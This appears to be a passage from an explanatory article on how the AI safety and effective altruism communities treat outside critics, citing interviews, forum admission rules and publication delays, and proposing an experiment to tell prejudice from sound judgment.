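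Complaints about status also come from inside the community. *Epistemics Part 1*, from Thorstad's blog *Reflective Altruism*, praises effective altruism for letting anyone speak but adds that "not everyone's voice is treated equally". It notes that young authors without advanced degrees in their subjects wrote many of the movement's best-known texts, and asks whether members should defer more to traditional scholarship. In *Against EA-Community-Received-Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, an AI safety researcher criticizes the community's views on, for example, the value of peer review and of the forum itself. Doubts about the risk don't explain this complaint, since the researcher puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10 percent.

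The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only after they have earned "significant trust" from existing members, according to Transformer. Working on alignment professionally is not enough. A skeptic can still post on LessWrong, but is unlikely to earn members' trust by arguing that the whole subject is based on a mistake.

The distrust has been mutual, according to Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally. She told Transformer that academics used to regard people in AI safety as if they were recruiting for a religion. Safety researchers also have a practical reason not to wait for academic journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. But this delay doesn't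 explain why researchers would neglect a book that has been available since 1972.

### Prejudice or judgment?

We can't tell from Ahmed's interviews, Roytburg and Miller's network or Field's questionnaire whether people ignore a critic's argument because it is weak or because of who made it. In either case, they don't cite the critic, write papers with the critic or award the critic a prize. For some critics, both explanations may be correct.

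There is a little evidence that safety researchers simply neglect critics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish at machine learning conferences. According to Transformer, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. None of these reasons concerns the quality of anyone's arguments. But researchers who never submit papers to a conference may still read what its participants write.

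Whether an argument later proved sound also doesn't reliably show whether people had good reason to neglect it. Researchers in 1965 had reasonable grounds for doubting Dreyfus, but they were wrong about written rules. Someone who ignored Landgrebe and Smith after a few minutes of a podcast may have been right by luck.

An experiment could better separate the two explanations by asking AI safety researchers to rate the same argument, attributed to a colleague in half the copies and to an outside philosopher in the rest. If the copies attributed to the philosopher got lower ratings, the quality of the argument could not explain the difference. No one is known to have tried this, either with safety researchers or with the skeptics who dismiss them.
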